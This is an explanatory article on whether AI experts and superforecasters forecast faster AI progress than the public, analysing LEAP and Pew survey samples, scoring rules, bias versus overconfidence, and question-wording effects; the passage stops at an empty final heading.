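# Do people who follow AI closely forecast faster progress than the public, and is their optimism biased?

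## Who is being compared, and what would count as bias?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely, whether as researchers, policy specialists or keen amateurs, usually expect faster progress than the general public does. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, given either as a date or as the probability of reaching it by a date. Forecasters argue most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. "Optimism" here means expecting fast progress, whether or not the forecaster welcomes it.

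If people who know more about AI expect advances sooner than the public does, perhaps the public should move its forecasts towards theirs. Similarly, if geologists think a landslide is more likely than the villagers below the hillside do, the villagers should move towards the geologists' view.

The argument fails if following AI distorts judgement, or if the people who follow it were unusual to begin with. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* raises the second possibility. People who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to enter the field, in which case they would forecast earlier dates for reasons unrelated to what they learned there. Under either explanation, people who follow AI would forecast faster progress than the public. Distinguishing the two requires being clear about who is in each group, what questions they answered, and which kind of mistake counts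 as bias.

### The groups

The largest current source of comparable forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Computer scientists mostly qualified through citation counts or top-rated conference papers, and economists through highly cited work on AI and technology, membership of a standing panel of economists or attendance at specialist conferences. Industry staff qualified by contributing to leading models or working at heavily funded companies, and policy researchers by working at prominent institutions. The institute also took recommendations from people it had already invited.

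The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, used a different rule for choosing experts. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 US residents who had written or presented for one of 21 AI conferences and who confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, social science and ethics as well as engineering, so an expert in Pew's survey, like an economist on LEAP, may never have trained a model.

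Survey results can depend on who responds as well as who is invited. Among LEAP's experts, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. This count was deliberately broad and included anyone working on AI safety or existential risk. Staff of the top AI laboratories were underrepresented, making up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and found that the headline results barely changed. That is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for recorded traits. If more excitable economists were more likely to reply than calmer ones, weighting by age or employer would not correct for it. Pew left its expert answers unweighted because there is no reliable census of AI experts to weight them to.

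Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions, so they weren't chosen for enthusiasm about AI. LEAP invited 67 and has 60, so even if those keen on AI were more likely to accept, that could have changed the group only slightly.

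Attentive amateurs are harder to define. Many of them post forecasts on Metaculus, a website anyone can use without a professional qualification or a track record. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Metaculus users as "unusually into AI".

Pew and LEAP also sample "the public" differently. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. LEAP's 1,400 are mostly people who had put unusual effort into the institute's earlier studies on an online research platform. Their responses are reweighted to match the US population more closely on age, income, education, party and other traits. Every LEAP respondent also sees background material and past data before answering. The median member of the public spends 29 minutes on a survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. After several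 rounds, even a superforecaster who started out indifferent to AI has spent a fair amount of time studying it.

Being "AI-aware" is a matter of degree, and people who share another label, such as superforecaster, can differ in it. 80,000 Hours contrasts two groups of superforecasters. The 33 who gave AGI dates in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lacked expertise in AI. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had engaged with the subject much more deeply, gave far earlier dates in 2023. The difference may reflect timing as well as knowledge, since ChatGPT came out between the two exercises and Samotsvety's own dates had moved earlier since 2022.

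### Asking for a date

The simplest timeline is a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP's spring 2026 survey, which included a question on when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Each expert gave her own median year, and the median of those years was 2030.

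In another format, forecasters give the probability that something will happen by a fixed year. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000) by 2040. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

Asking for percentiles captures a forecaster's uncertainty as well as her best guess. She gives a 25th percentile, a value she thinks the outcome has only a 25% chance of falling below, then a 50th and a 75th. The spring survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It first asked for the probability that most LEAP panellists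 would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did, and the median expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

A panellist who gave exactly those answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. She would reach even odds only when the conditional probability rose to 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. A survey that asked her for one unconditional year would have recorded a later date, even though her beliefs were the same.

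The Forecasting Research Institute has itself missed a distinction of this sort. LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. These are different quantities, since someone might be 95% sure that "moderate" will get the most votes and still expect 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid". The institute revised its wording after criticism that commenters recorded under the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

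The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects (the wording of a question shifts the answer), anchoring (a number shown beforehand shifts the answer) and selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. When two groups answer differently worded questions, the wording may explain some of the gap between them.

### What a proper scoring rule rewards

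Once a question's outcome is known, a scoring rule gives the forecast a numerical score based on that outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives her a worse expected score.

The Brier score, which LEAP uses for probabilities, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Her expected score is:

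- if she reports 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- if she reports 90%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Exaggeration costs her 0.04 on average, and so would false modesty of the same size.

Good Judgment Open also uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic one, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes. The choice matters most for unlikely events. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are about 4.6 and 6.9. If AI made a sudden jump, someone who had all but ruled it out would therefore look much worse under the logarithmic score.

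LEAP scores percentile forecasts with an asymmetric rule. At the 25th percentile, guessing too high is penalized three times as heavily as guessing too low by the same amount, and at the 75th percentile the weights are reversed. Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting their true estimate of each percentile.

None of this makes anyone's beliefs accurate. A researcher who sincerely expects AGI far too early still gets her best expected score by reporting that belief. The money is also a weak incentive on distant questions, since nobody will be paid for a forecast about 2050 for a long time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can tempt people into extreme forecasts, even under a proper scoring rule.

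### Wrong, biased, overconfident

A forecaster is calibrated when the events to which she assigns probability *q* happen with frequency *q*. *Proper Scoring Rules* gives the example of snow falling on 90% of the days for which the forecast claimed a 90% chance of snow. This definition lets us distinguish four things that people tend to confuse.

Informed optimism is the tendency of better-informed people to forecast faster progress. So far it is only a difference between forecasts, which doesn't show who is wrong. If the experts' median forecast is 2035 and the public's is 2045, at least one median is wrong, and both may be.

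An error on one question is weak evidence about the person who made it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that an AI system will pass a test by December, and the system fails. She was wrong in the everyday sense, but she could still be perfectly calibrated, because a quarter of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 75% forecasts don't come true.

Forecasters can also make the same error without being biased. Bias here means systematic error in one direction relative to what the evidence available at the time supported, so people who reasoned well from the best figure they had were not biased, however far off their forecasts turn out to be. For example, LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and showed respondents a figure of 2% as the recent level. The median expert answered 18%. A later version of the paper behind the 2% figure gave a range of 1.6%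 to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If the true share in 2030 is well above 18%, some of the error may come from the low starting figure that every respondent saw.

Suppose a forecaster gave median years for twenty capabilities, all of which have since arrived, and seventeen came later than her median. An unbiased forecaster would expect about ten to come later, so her forecasts lean towards early dates, unless one shared surprise, such as a collapse in funding, delayed them all. The public could instead be biased towards late dates, if new systems keep arriving sooner than it expects, and the gap between the groups would then reflect the public's mistake.

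A forecaster is overconfident if her ranges are too narrow, even if they are not too early or too late. The range between her 25th and 75th percentiles should contain the outcome about half the time. If only four of twenty outcomes fall inside her ranges, with eight earlier and eight later, she is much too sure of herself but not biased. If ten fall inside and the other ten all come later, her ranges contain the right number of outcomes but are too early. An overconfident forecaster can keep her dates and widen the ranges around them, but a biased forecaster has to move her dates.

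### Fast is not the same as good

Surveys of attitudes towards AI cannot replace surveys of timelines, though people often quote the two together. A person can expect AGI within five years and dread it, or expect slow, modest improvements and welcome them.

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. These figures don't measure how soon respondents expect AI to advance. Experts also weren't optimistic about every effect, as 68.4% of them thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters.

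Pew's comparison, based on surveys from 2024, is also mainly about attitudes. It found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, and that 47% of experts and 11% of the public felt more excited than concerned. Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* comes closer to forecasting, because it covers how likely people think certain outcomes are, including higher productivity and AI that thinks on its own. But Murphy and colleagues object that Pew's 20-year questions have no measurable outcomes, so nobody can ever score the answers.

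The answers about jobs show that attitudes toward AI can be a poor guide to how fast people expect it to progress. In Pew's survey, 64% of the public but only 39% of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. People who expected AI to achieve very little would have no reason to predict job losses, so the public's pessimism is unlikely to be simple disbelief in the technology. For truck drivers, more experts than members of the public expected fewer jobs (62% versus 33%), which may well be because experts are more confident that the technology will work.

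The two surveys also have different results for the public. The share of experts who were positive is almost the same in both, at 56% in Pew's survey and 57.5% in LEAP's, but the public's share is 17% in Pew's and 42% in LEAP's. This 25-point difference is larger than the 15.5-point gap between experts and the public within LEAP. Attitudes may have changed in the almost two years between the surveys. But LEAP's public sample also consists largely of people who had already shown they were willing to spend weeks on forecasting research, and weighting by age and income does not correct for that.

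## How far apart are experts and the public when asked the same questions?

The median expert on LEAP expects faster progress than the median member of the public on most questions both groups have answered, and nearly twice as much progress on some. But answers vary so much within each group that many members of the public expect faster progress than many experts do.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives everyone the same questions, definitions, deadlines and background figures, so differences in wording can't explain the gap, though differences in who took part might.

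### Who took part

The institute ran its first three surveys, or waves, between June and November 2025. The first covered AI progress in general, the second covered AI in science and medicine, and the third covered how widely people would adopt AI and its social effects. Each wave had five or six questions, and panellists gave numerical forecasts and explained them in writing.

| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time | Hourly pay at that pace |
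|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes | about $227 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes | about $56 |
| General public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes | about $17 |

Panellists could also win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Superforecasters were paid half as much as experts but took twice as long, so pay doesn't seem to have determined effort. The survey platform stopped timing whenever someone left the page, so people who did outside research worked for longer than these times suggest. Murphy and colleagues also excluded anyone who averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation. This removed 35 people (2.5%) from the public sample and two from the expert sample.

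Of the 339 experts, 119 work in AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The institute listed 4,013 candidates in those four fields, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey. The response rate was 10.9% in policy, about 8.5% in both computer science and economics, and only 3.5% in industry. Other experts joined on a colleague's recommendation. The institute asked each invitee to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against experts recruiting their friends. It sent 172 more invitations based on these suggestions.

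For the public sample, the institute first invited about 2,600 people who had worked on its earlier projects through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. That pool had few older Republicans or people without a degree, so the institute recruited more of them.

The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the second survey drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

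### The medians for 2030

Three questions give a fair idea of the usual gap. Panellists forecast the best score any AI model would have achieved by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. They also forecast the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, and the share of US ride-hailing trips in cars that drive themselves without human intervention, even if only in certain places or conditions.

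| Forecast for 2030 | Recent level | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |

(The 2% is the figure panellists saw, which the institute has since replaced with 4.1%.)

On all three questions, the median member of the public expects a substantial rise, between a half and three-fifths as large as the median expert expects. For ride-hailing, the public's forecast is a rise from 0.27% to 12% of trips in six years, more than a fortyfold increase.

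Experts also considered dramatic outcomes more likely. Murphy and colleagues found that 23% of experts but only 6% of the public had a median forecast score of at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, which would leave the benchmark with little left to measure. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car, and the public gave 43%. For AI mattering as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, the averages were 32% and 22%.

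Some gaps were smaller. The institute asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would mention AI methods in their abstracts by 2030. Murphy and colleagues summarize the answers as roughly 30% for experts and 20% for the public, but their figures for each field are closer together. Experts forecast 32% for physics and 37% for each of the other two fields, while the public forecast 27% and 30%. The two groups gave much the same answers for every date when asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

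### Counting all the forecasts

To avoid relying on a few striking examples, Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on every forecast where a higher number clearly meant faster progress, or where they could average or flip the answers so that it did. They left out employment, for instance, because faster AI progress could mean either more jobs or fewer. Fourteen questions qualified. Most asked about several years, and many asked for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each year. They counted each combination of year and percentile as a separate forecast, for a total of 68.

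For each of the 68 forecasts, Murphy and colleagues ran a Mann-Whitney U test, which pools both groups' answers, ranks them, and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would usually produce. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts (48) and more in 21% (14). The test detected no difference in the remaining 9% (6). If the two groups had identical views, about three of the 68 results would have been significant by chance at the 5% threshold the researchers used. The tests found 62 significant differences, so the gap is real, at least among the people who answered.

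The 71% figure is less reliable because it depends on how many forecasts each question supplied. The drug-discovery question was about what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. It covered three years with three percentiles each, so it counts nine times. Those nine forecasts include four of the 14 on which the public expected faster progress and two of the six with no detectable difference. Without that question, the public would have expected slower progress in 76% of forecasts and faster progress in 17%.

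Some of the 14 questions also measure how fast people expect AI to improve only fairly indirectly. Three asked panellists to predict what LEAP's panellists would say in 2030 about AI's cognitive limitations, barriers to adoption and the general pace of progress. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly might still misjudge how many experts will acknowledge that it has. Another question treats higher electricity use as a sign of faster progress, even though more efficient chips, which are also a kind of progress, would reduce electricity use.

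### How much the groups overlap

A significance test shows whether there is a difference, not how big it is. With more than a thousand members of the public in the sample, even a slight difference can pass. For the size of the gap, Murphy and colleagues use Cliff's delta, which compares every expert with every member of the public:

δ = (share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher) − (share of pairs in which it is lower)

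Delta would be 1 if every expert gave a higher forecast than every member of the public, and 0 if experts were higher as often as they were lower.

The driverless-car question illustrates how delta is calculated. A quarter of experts gave a median forecast of 10% or less for 2030, half gave 20% or less, and a quarter gave 40% or more. For the public, these figures were 5%, 12% and 29%. Suppose there were only three experts, who answered 10%, 20% and 40%, and three members of the public, who answered 5%, 12% and 29%. Pairing each expert with each member of the public gives nine pairs. The 10% forecast is higher than one of the public's forecasts, the 20% forecast is higher than two, and the 40% forecast is higher than all three. Experts are therefore higher in six pairs and lower in three, so delta is (6 − 3) / 9, or 0.33. Delta for the full samples was 0.26.

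Averaged over all 68 forecasts, delta was 0.16. If nobody's answers tie, this means that when a random expert is paired with a random member of the public, the expert expects faster progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public does in 42%. Murphy and colleagues describe this as a randomly selected expert being 16% more likely to predict faster progress "than would be expected by random chance", which is easy to misread as saying that experts' forecasts are 16% higher.

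If both groups' answers followed bell curves of the same width, a delta of 0.16 would mean that the curves overlapped by about 89% and that the median expert stood at about the 61st percentile of the public. Real forecasts are more lopsided than bell curves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post summarizes this finding in a heading as experts predicting "much faster" progress than the public. That is fair for the medians on driverless cars and AI-assisted work, but it obscures how much the two groups overlap. More than a quarter of the public expects more driverless trips than the median expert does, and a quarter of the experts expect fewer than the median member of the public. Answers to questions like these vary so much within each group that the groups can overlap even when one median is nearly double the other.

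The average also obscures differences between percentiles. On driverless cars, and on drug discovery in 2040, the gap between experts and the public was wider at higher percentiles, so the groups disagreed most about how much might happen. For driverless trips in 2030, delta was 0.12 at the 25th percentile, 0.26 at the median and 0.35 at the 75th. For drug discovery in 2040, it was 0.12, 0.28 and 0.37. For drug discovery in 2027 and 2030, however, the gap was widest at the 25th percentile.

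The median member of the public put the 25th and 75th percentiles for driverless trips in 2030 at 5% and 20%. The median expert put them at 8% and 35%, a range nearly twice as wide. More generally, individuals' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts but only 37% in the public's, and the rest comes from disagreement between people. Members of the public who give low forecasts are therefore often also fairly confident that the outcome won't be high. Whether that confidence is misplaced depends on outcomes that mostly aren't known yet, but comparing only the medians would miss this difference in confidence.

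### The spring 2026 survey

The gap was much wider in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours or more. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

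Yet the groups hardly differed about the near future. The institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, again with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. (METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes three days before the survey closed, so some panellists may have known about it when they answered.)

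The public's two answers look odd together because they imply a sharp slowdown. A rise from 1.5 to 3 hours by the end of 2026 is one doubling in about eight months, but in the public's median forecast, the rise from 3 to 8 hours, which is less than one and a half doublings, takes about ten more years. The experts' medians imply a much milder slowdown, with about one and a quarter further doublings in three or four years. The superforecasters' medians imply a similar increase in one to two years.

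These are medians of two separate sets of answers, so perhaps no single respondent held such a view. Some people may also have doubted that AI would ever pass the eight-hour mark reliably and given a very late year, which would make the public's median later. Still, the groups seem to view recent progress similarly and disagree about how long it will last.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to the same survey's question about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median forecast for the year of that agreement was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

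The three-year difference is small compared with the 26 years between the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles. The answer also depends on panellists' willingness to call a system AGI. If they are slow to do so, AGI could exist for some time before most of them agree that it does. In a footnote to its post, the institute describes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be harder to meet. The post gives no AGI date for the public, so it can't be used to compare experts with the public on the question that gets the most attention.

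The institute repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. The scale is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so the 0.81-point difference between experts and the public is larger than it sounds.

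The next wave is less useful here, because a difference between experts and the public on its questions wouldn't show which group expects faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions on catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, smaller harms from AI, losses to cybercrime, the erosion of democracy and government restrictions on releasing AI models. Someone who expects AI to advance very quickly could think a catastrophe unlikely because she trusts people to control it. Fear of what criminals will do with existing models is also compatible with expecting slow progress.

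### Could experts simply know the current figures?

An obvious explanation for the gap is that most people don't know what AI can already do. Someone who thinks driverless taxis are still experimental will expect fewer of them in 2030.

LEAP's design removes much of the difference in what panellists know about current levels. The institute showed them all the same recent data, often on a chart where they could drag a point to make their forecast. Everyone could see that the best model had solved 19% of the FrontierMath problems, and everyone saw the same 2% figure for AI-assisted work. The median expert still forecast much higher values than the median member of the public on both questions, so ignorance of the current level can't explain the whole gap.

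Differences in knowledge could still explain part of the gap. Some respondents may have skimmed the background material, and the public spent 15 minutes less on the median survey than experts did. Experts also know things that a chart doesn't show, such as why scores have been rising or what researchers plan to try next. Several experts who gave high forecasts for FrontierMath argued that the methods behind the latest models were new and had plenty of room to improve, an argument that someone who had seen only the scores could not make.

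Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background information makes panellists' forecasts less independent. It probably also brings the experts' and the public's answers closer together, since everyone starts from the same number. If so, experts and members of the public who answered without preparation would differ by more than LEAP's panellists do. In the spring survey, the two groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, which fits this explanation, because people who have just seen the same figure have less room to disagree about the next eight months than about the next ten years.

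### Could the samples produce the gap?

The people in LEAP's public sample have taken part in weeks-long research projects and are more interested in forecasting than most people, which weighting can't correct. If people who enjoy this kind of work also follow technology more closely, the gap between experts and the general public is larger than LEAP's figures suggest. A larger gap seems more likely than a smaller one, but nobody has tested this by giving LEAP's questions to a randomly recruited sample.

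Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's low forecasts. Murphy and colleagues had earlier forecasts from 832 of these people on 24 short-term questions, such as the U.S. temperature in May 2025 and Meta's share price at the end of that month. They compared the more accurate half of the group with the less accurate half on the same 68 AI forecasts. The two groups didn't differ detectably on 50% of the forecasts, while the more accurate group predicted less progress on 28% and more on 22%. On driverless cars, the less accurate people tended to give higher forecasts, which if anything narrowed the gap with experts. The links between accuracy and AI forecasts were all weak, and skill at answering the short-term questions may not carry over to AI.

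The experts who answered included too many people with ties to effective altruism and too few staff of the top AI laboratories. Many people with those ties work on risks from advanced AI and may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do. The shortage of laboratory staff could have the opposite effect if the people who build the most capable systems expect the fastest progress.

Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts respondents' weights so that the sample matches the target group on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match at once. After raking, someone with ties to effective altruism counts for roughly half as much as before, and someone at a top laboratory for roughly twice as much. Across the three waves, the typical effect on an expert median was zero. The largest change lowered one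 median by 0.38 standard deviations, which is not trivial, but most were far smaller.

A rough calculation shows why such a large imbalance made so little difference. In the worst case, where every expert with ties to effective altruism gave a forecast above the expert median, halving their share from 28% to 14% would move the median down to what had been the 42nd percentile. On driverless cars, that would be between 10% and 20%, probably still above the public's 12%.

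Murphy and colleagues report weighted medians, but they calculated the significance tests and Cliff's delta from unweighted answers. They plan to add weights later. Weighting hardly changed the medians, so it would probably not affect most of the 68 results, though a few that barely passed the significance threshold could change.

The more serious problem is the 93% of listed candidates who never completed a survey, because weighting can correct only for traits that the institute recorded. Suppose the experts on its lists held the same views as the public, but the half who expected faster progress were twice as likely to reply as the other half. Two-thirds of the experts who answered would then come from the faster half. Experts would appear to expect faster progress than the public, with a Cliff's delta of about 0.17, which is almost exactly LEAP's average.

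Response rates can differ twofold between groups, since policy researchers were three times as likely to take part as people in industry. But no evidence shows that response rates varied with opinions about AI, and a twofold difference wouldn't explain the larger gaps. The difference would have to be about threefold to produce the delta of 0.26 for driverless cars, and nearly sixfold to produce the delta of 0.35 at the 75th percentile.

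Nearly all the superforecasters whom the institute invited joined the panel, yet their median year for eight-hour software tasks was nine years earlier than the public's, so response rates alone can't account for the difference. Superforecasters also differ from the public in other ways, including their record of accuracy and the hour and a half they typically spend on each survey.

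## Do better-informed groups always give earlier dates?

Better-informed groups do not always give earlier dates. The public sometimes expects faster progress than experts do, and among people who know a lot about AI, technical credentials are a poor predictor of who will give the earliest date. Some of these exceptions show how knowledge affects forecasts, while others probably come from how a question was worded.

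### Drugs, tiny companies and economic growth

LEAP's drug-discovery question counted only drugs found with AI methods that became available after 2022. The public expected these drugs to make up a larger share of sales in 2027 than experts did. For 2040, the public's median forecast was lower, at 15% compared with 25% for experts.

The switch makes sense if experts know more about both drug development and AI. A new drug usually spends years in clinical trials before regulators approve it, so very few drugs discovered with recent methods could be on sale by 2027, however good the methods are. Someone who has read that AI is designing medicines but has never thought about trials might guess too high. By 2040 the trials will have had time to finish, so the answer depends much more on how good AI becomes.

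The public also gave a slightly earlier date than experts and superforecasters on one business question, the reverse of the usual order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers LEAP's fourth wave, which included a question about when three very small companies would each be worth $10 billion, presumably because AI would do the work of most of their staff. The public's median was 2031, the experts' 2032 and the superforecasters' 2033.

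Economic growth gives a clearer example. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how fast the US economy would grow in the late 2040s if AI progress were rapid. The median economist said 3.5% a year, the median superforecaster 4.0%, the median member of the public 4.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the public's median (4.1% to 5.0%) lies above the economists' (3.0% to 4.0%), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between those two groups.

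The question assumes rapid progress and asks only what would follow, so this isn't a timeline. It does show that "better informed" can mean knowing more about recent advances in AI or knowing more about what holds growth back. Economists know more than the public about what holds growth back, and in their written explanations they often mentioned past growth rates and the time firms take to reorganize around a new technology. Knowing about such obstacles tends to make forecasts slower, and knowing about recent AI advances tends to make them faster.

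### What share of the panel will say "rapid"?

The best-known case in which the public appears to expect faster progress than experts is LEAP's first survey, which described three scenarios for AI's capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 26% among the public and 23% among experts.

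These percentages are hard to interpret because they are forecasts of the panel's vote, but the institute at first reported them as the chance of each scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared them to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, her chance of victory might be 70% or 90%, but it isn't 55%.

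*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, takes the argument further. To predict the panel's vote, a respondent has to consider how likely rapid progress is, how many panellists would recognise it if it happened, and how many would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the share of panellists the respondent expects, on average, to choose "rapid". In titotal's example, someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 35%.

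The same reasoning shows how the reversal could arise among people who hold the opposite views. Suppose an expert and a member of the public have these beliefs:

| | Expert | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 12% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 75% | 70% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 10% | 20% |

For the expert, the best answer is 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 10% = 23%. For the member of the public, it is 0.12 × 70% + 0.88 × 20% = 26%. These match the averages that LEAP found, yet the expert thinks rapid progress is much more likely. The member of the public gives the higher answer only because she trusts the panel less.

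Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't restate at the end what respondents had to estimate. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. If so, the answers mix several quantities that nobody can separate.

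The institute defended parts of the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a question about the scenarios might have no agreed answer, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a LEAP author, added that asking about the panel helps with stubborn respondents, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still honestly predict how other panellists will vote. He also said that an error on one question did little damage because the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this last point. The corrected report says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

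Bouchard also objected to the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, so the slowest option might already describe more progress than many people expected. But Murphy and colleagues had summarized this scenario as a plateau close to current capabilities, and one of the report's authors said some panellists thought AI had already reached it. People who disagree this much about what AI can do today can choose different scenarios while expecting the same future.

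So the three-point reversal is very weak evidence that the public expects faster progress, and it would be almost no evidence if another survey hadn't found something similar.

### The same scenarios with better wording

Karger and colleagues used very similar scenarios in their survey of economic forecasts, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They still referred to a panel of experts, but this time they asked for the probability that the panel would judge each scenario the best match. The average answers were:

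| Scenario | AI experts | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.1% | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | 45.9% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | 16.1% | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The public again gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than any other group did. But it also gave the slow scenario a higher probability than AI experts or economists did, so it makes little sense to say that the public expected faster progress. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, higher than the public's 59%.

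The public's answers are more spread out, as one would expect from people who are less sure. Someone with no idea how fast AI will progress might give each of three scenarios a probability of about a third, which would put her well above every group's average for "rapid" even though she has no reason to expect it. The gap between the public and the AI experts is also only two points, which could easily be chance, since there were only 52 AI experts and the middle half of them gave answers between 5% and 20%.

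But uncertainty can't explain every answer to a question about probabilities. When LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, the public gave lower probabilities than experts to the most dramatic levels. The scale for that question was longer and used familiar technologies as reference points, which may have helped people express low expectations.

### How much can wording move an answer?

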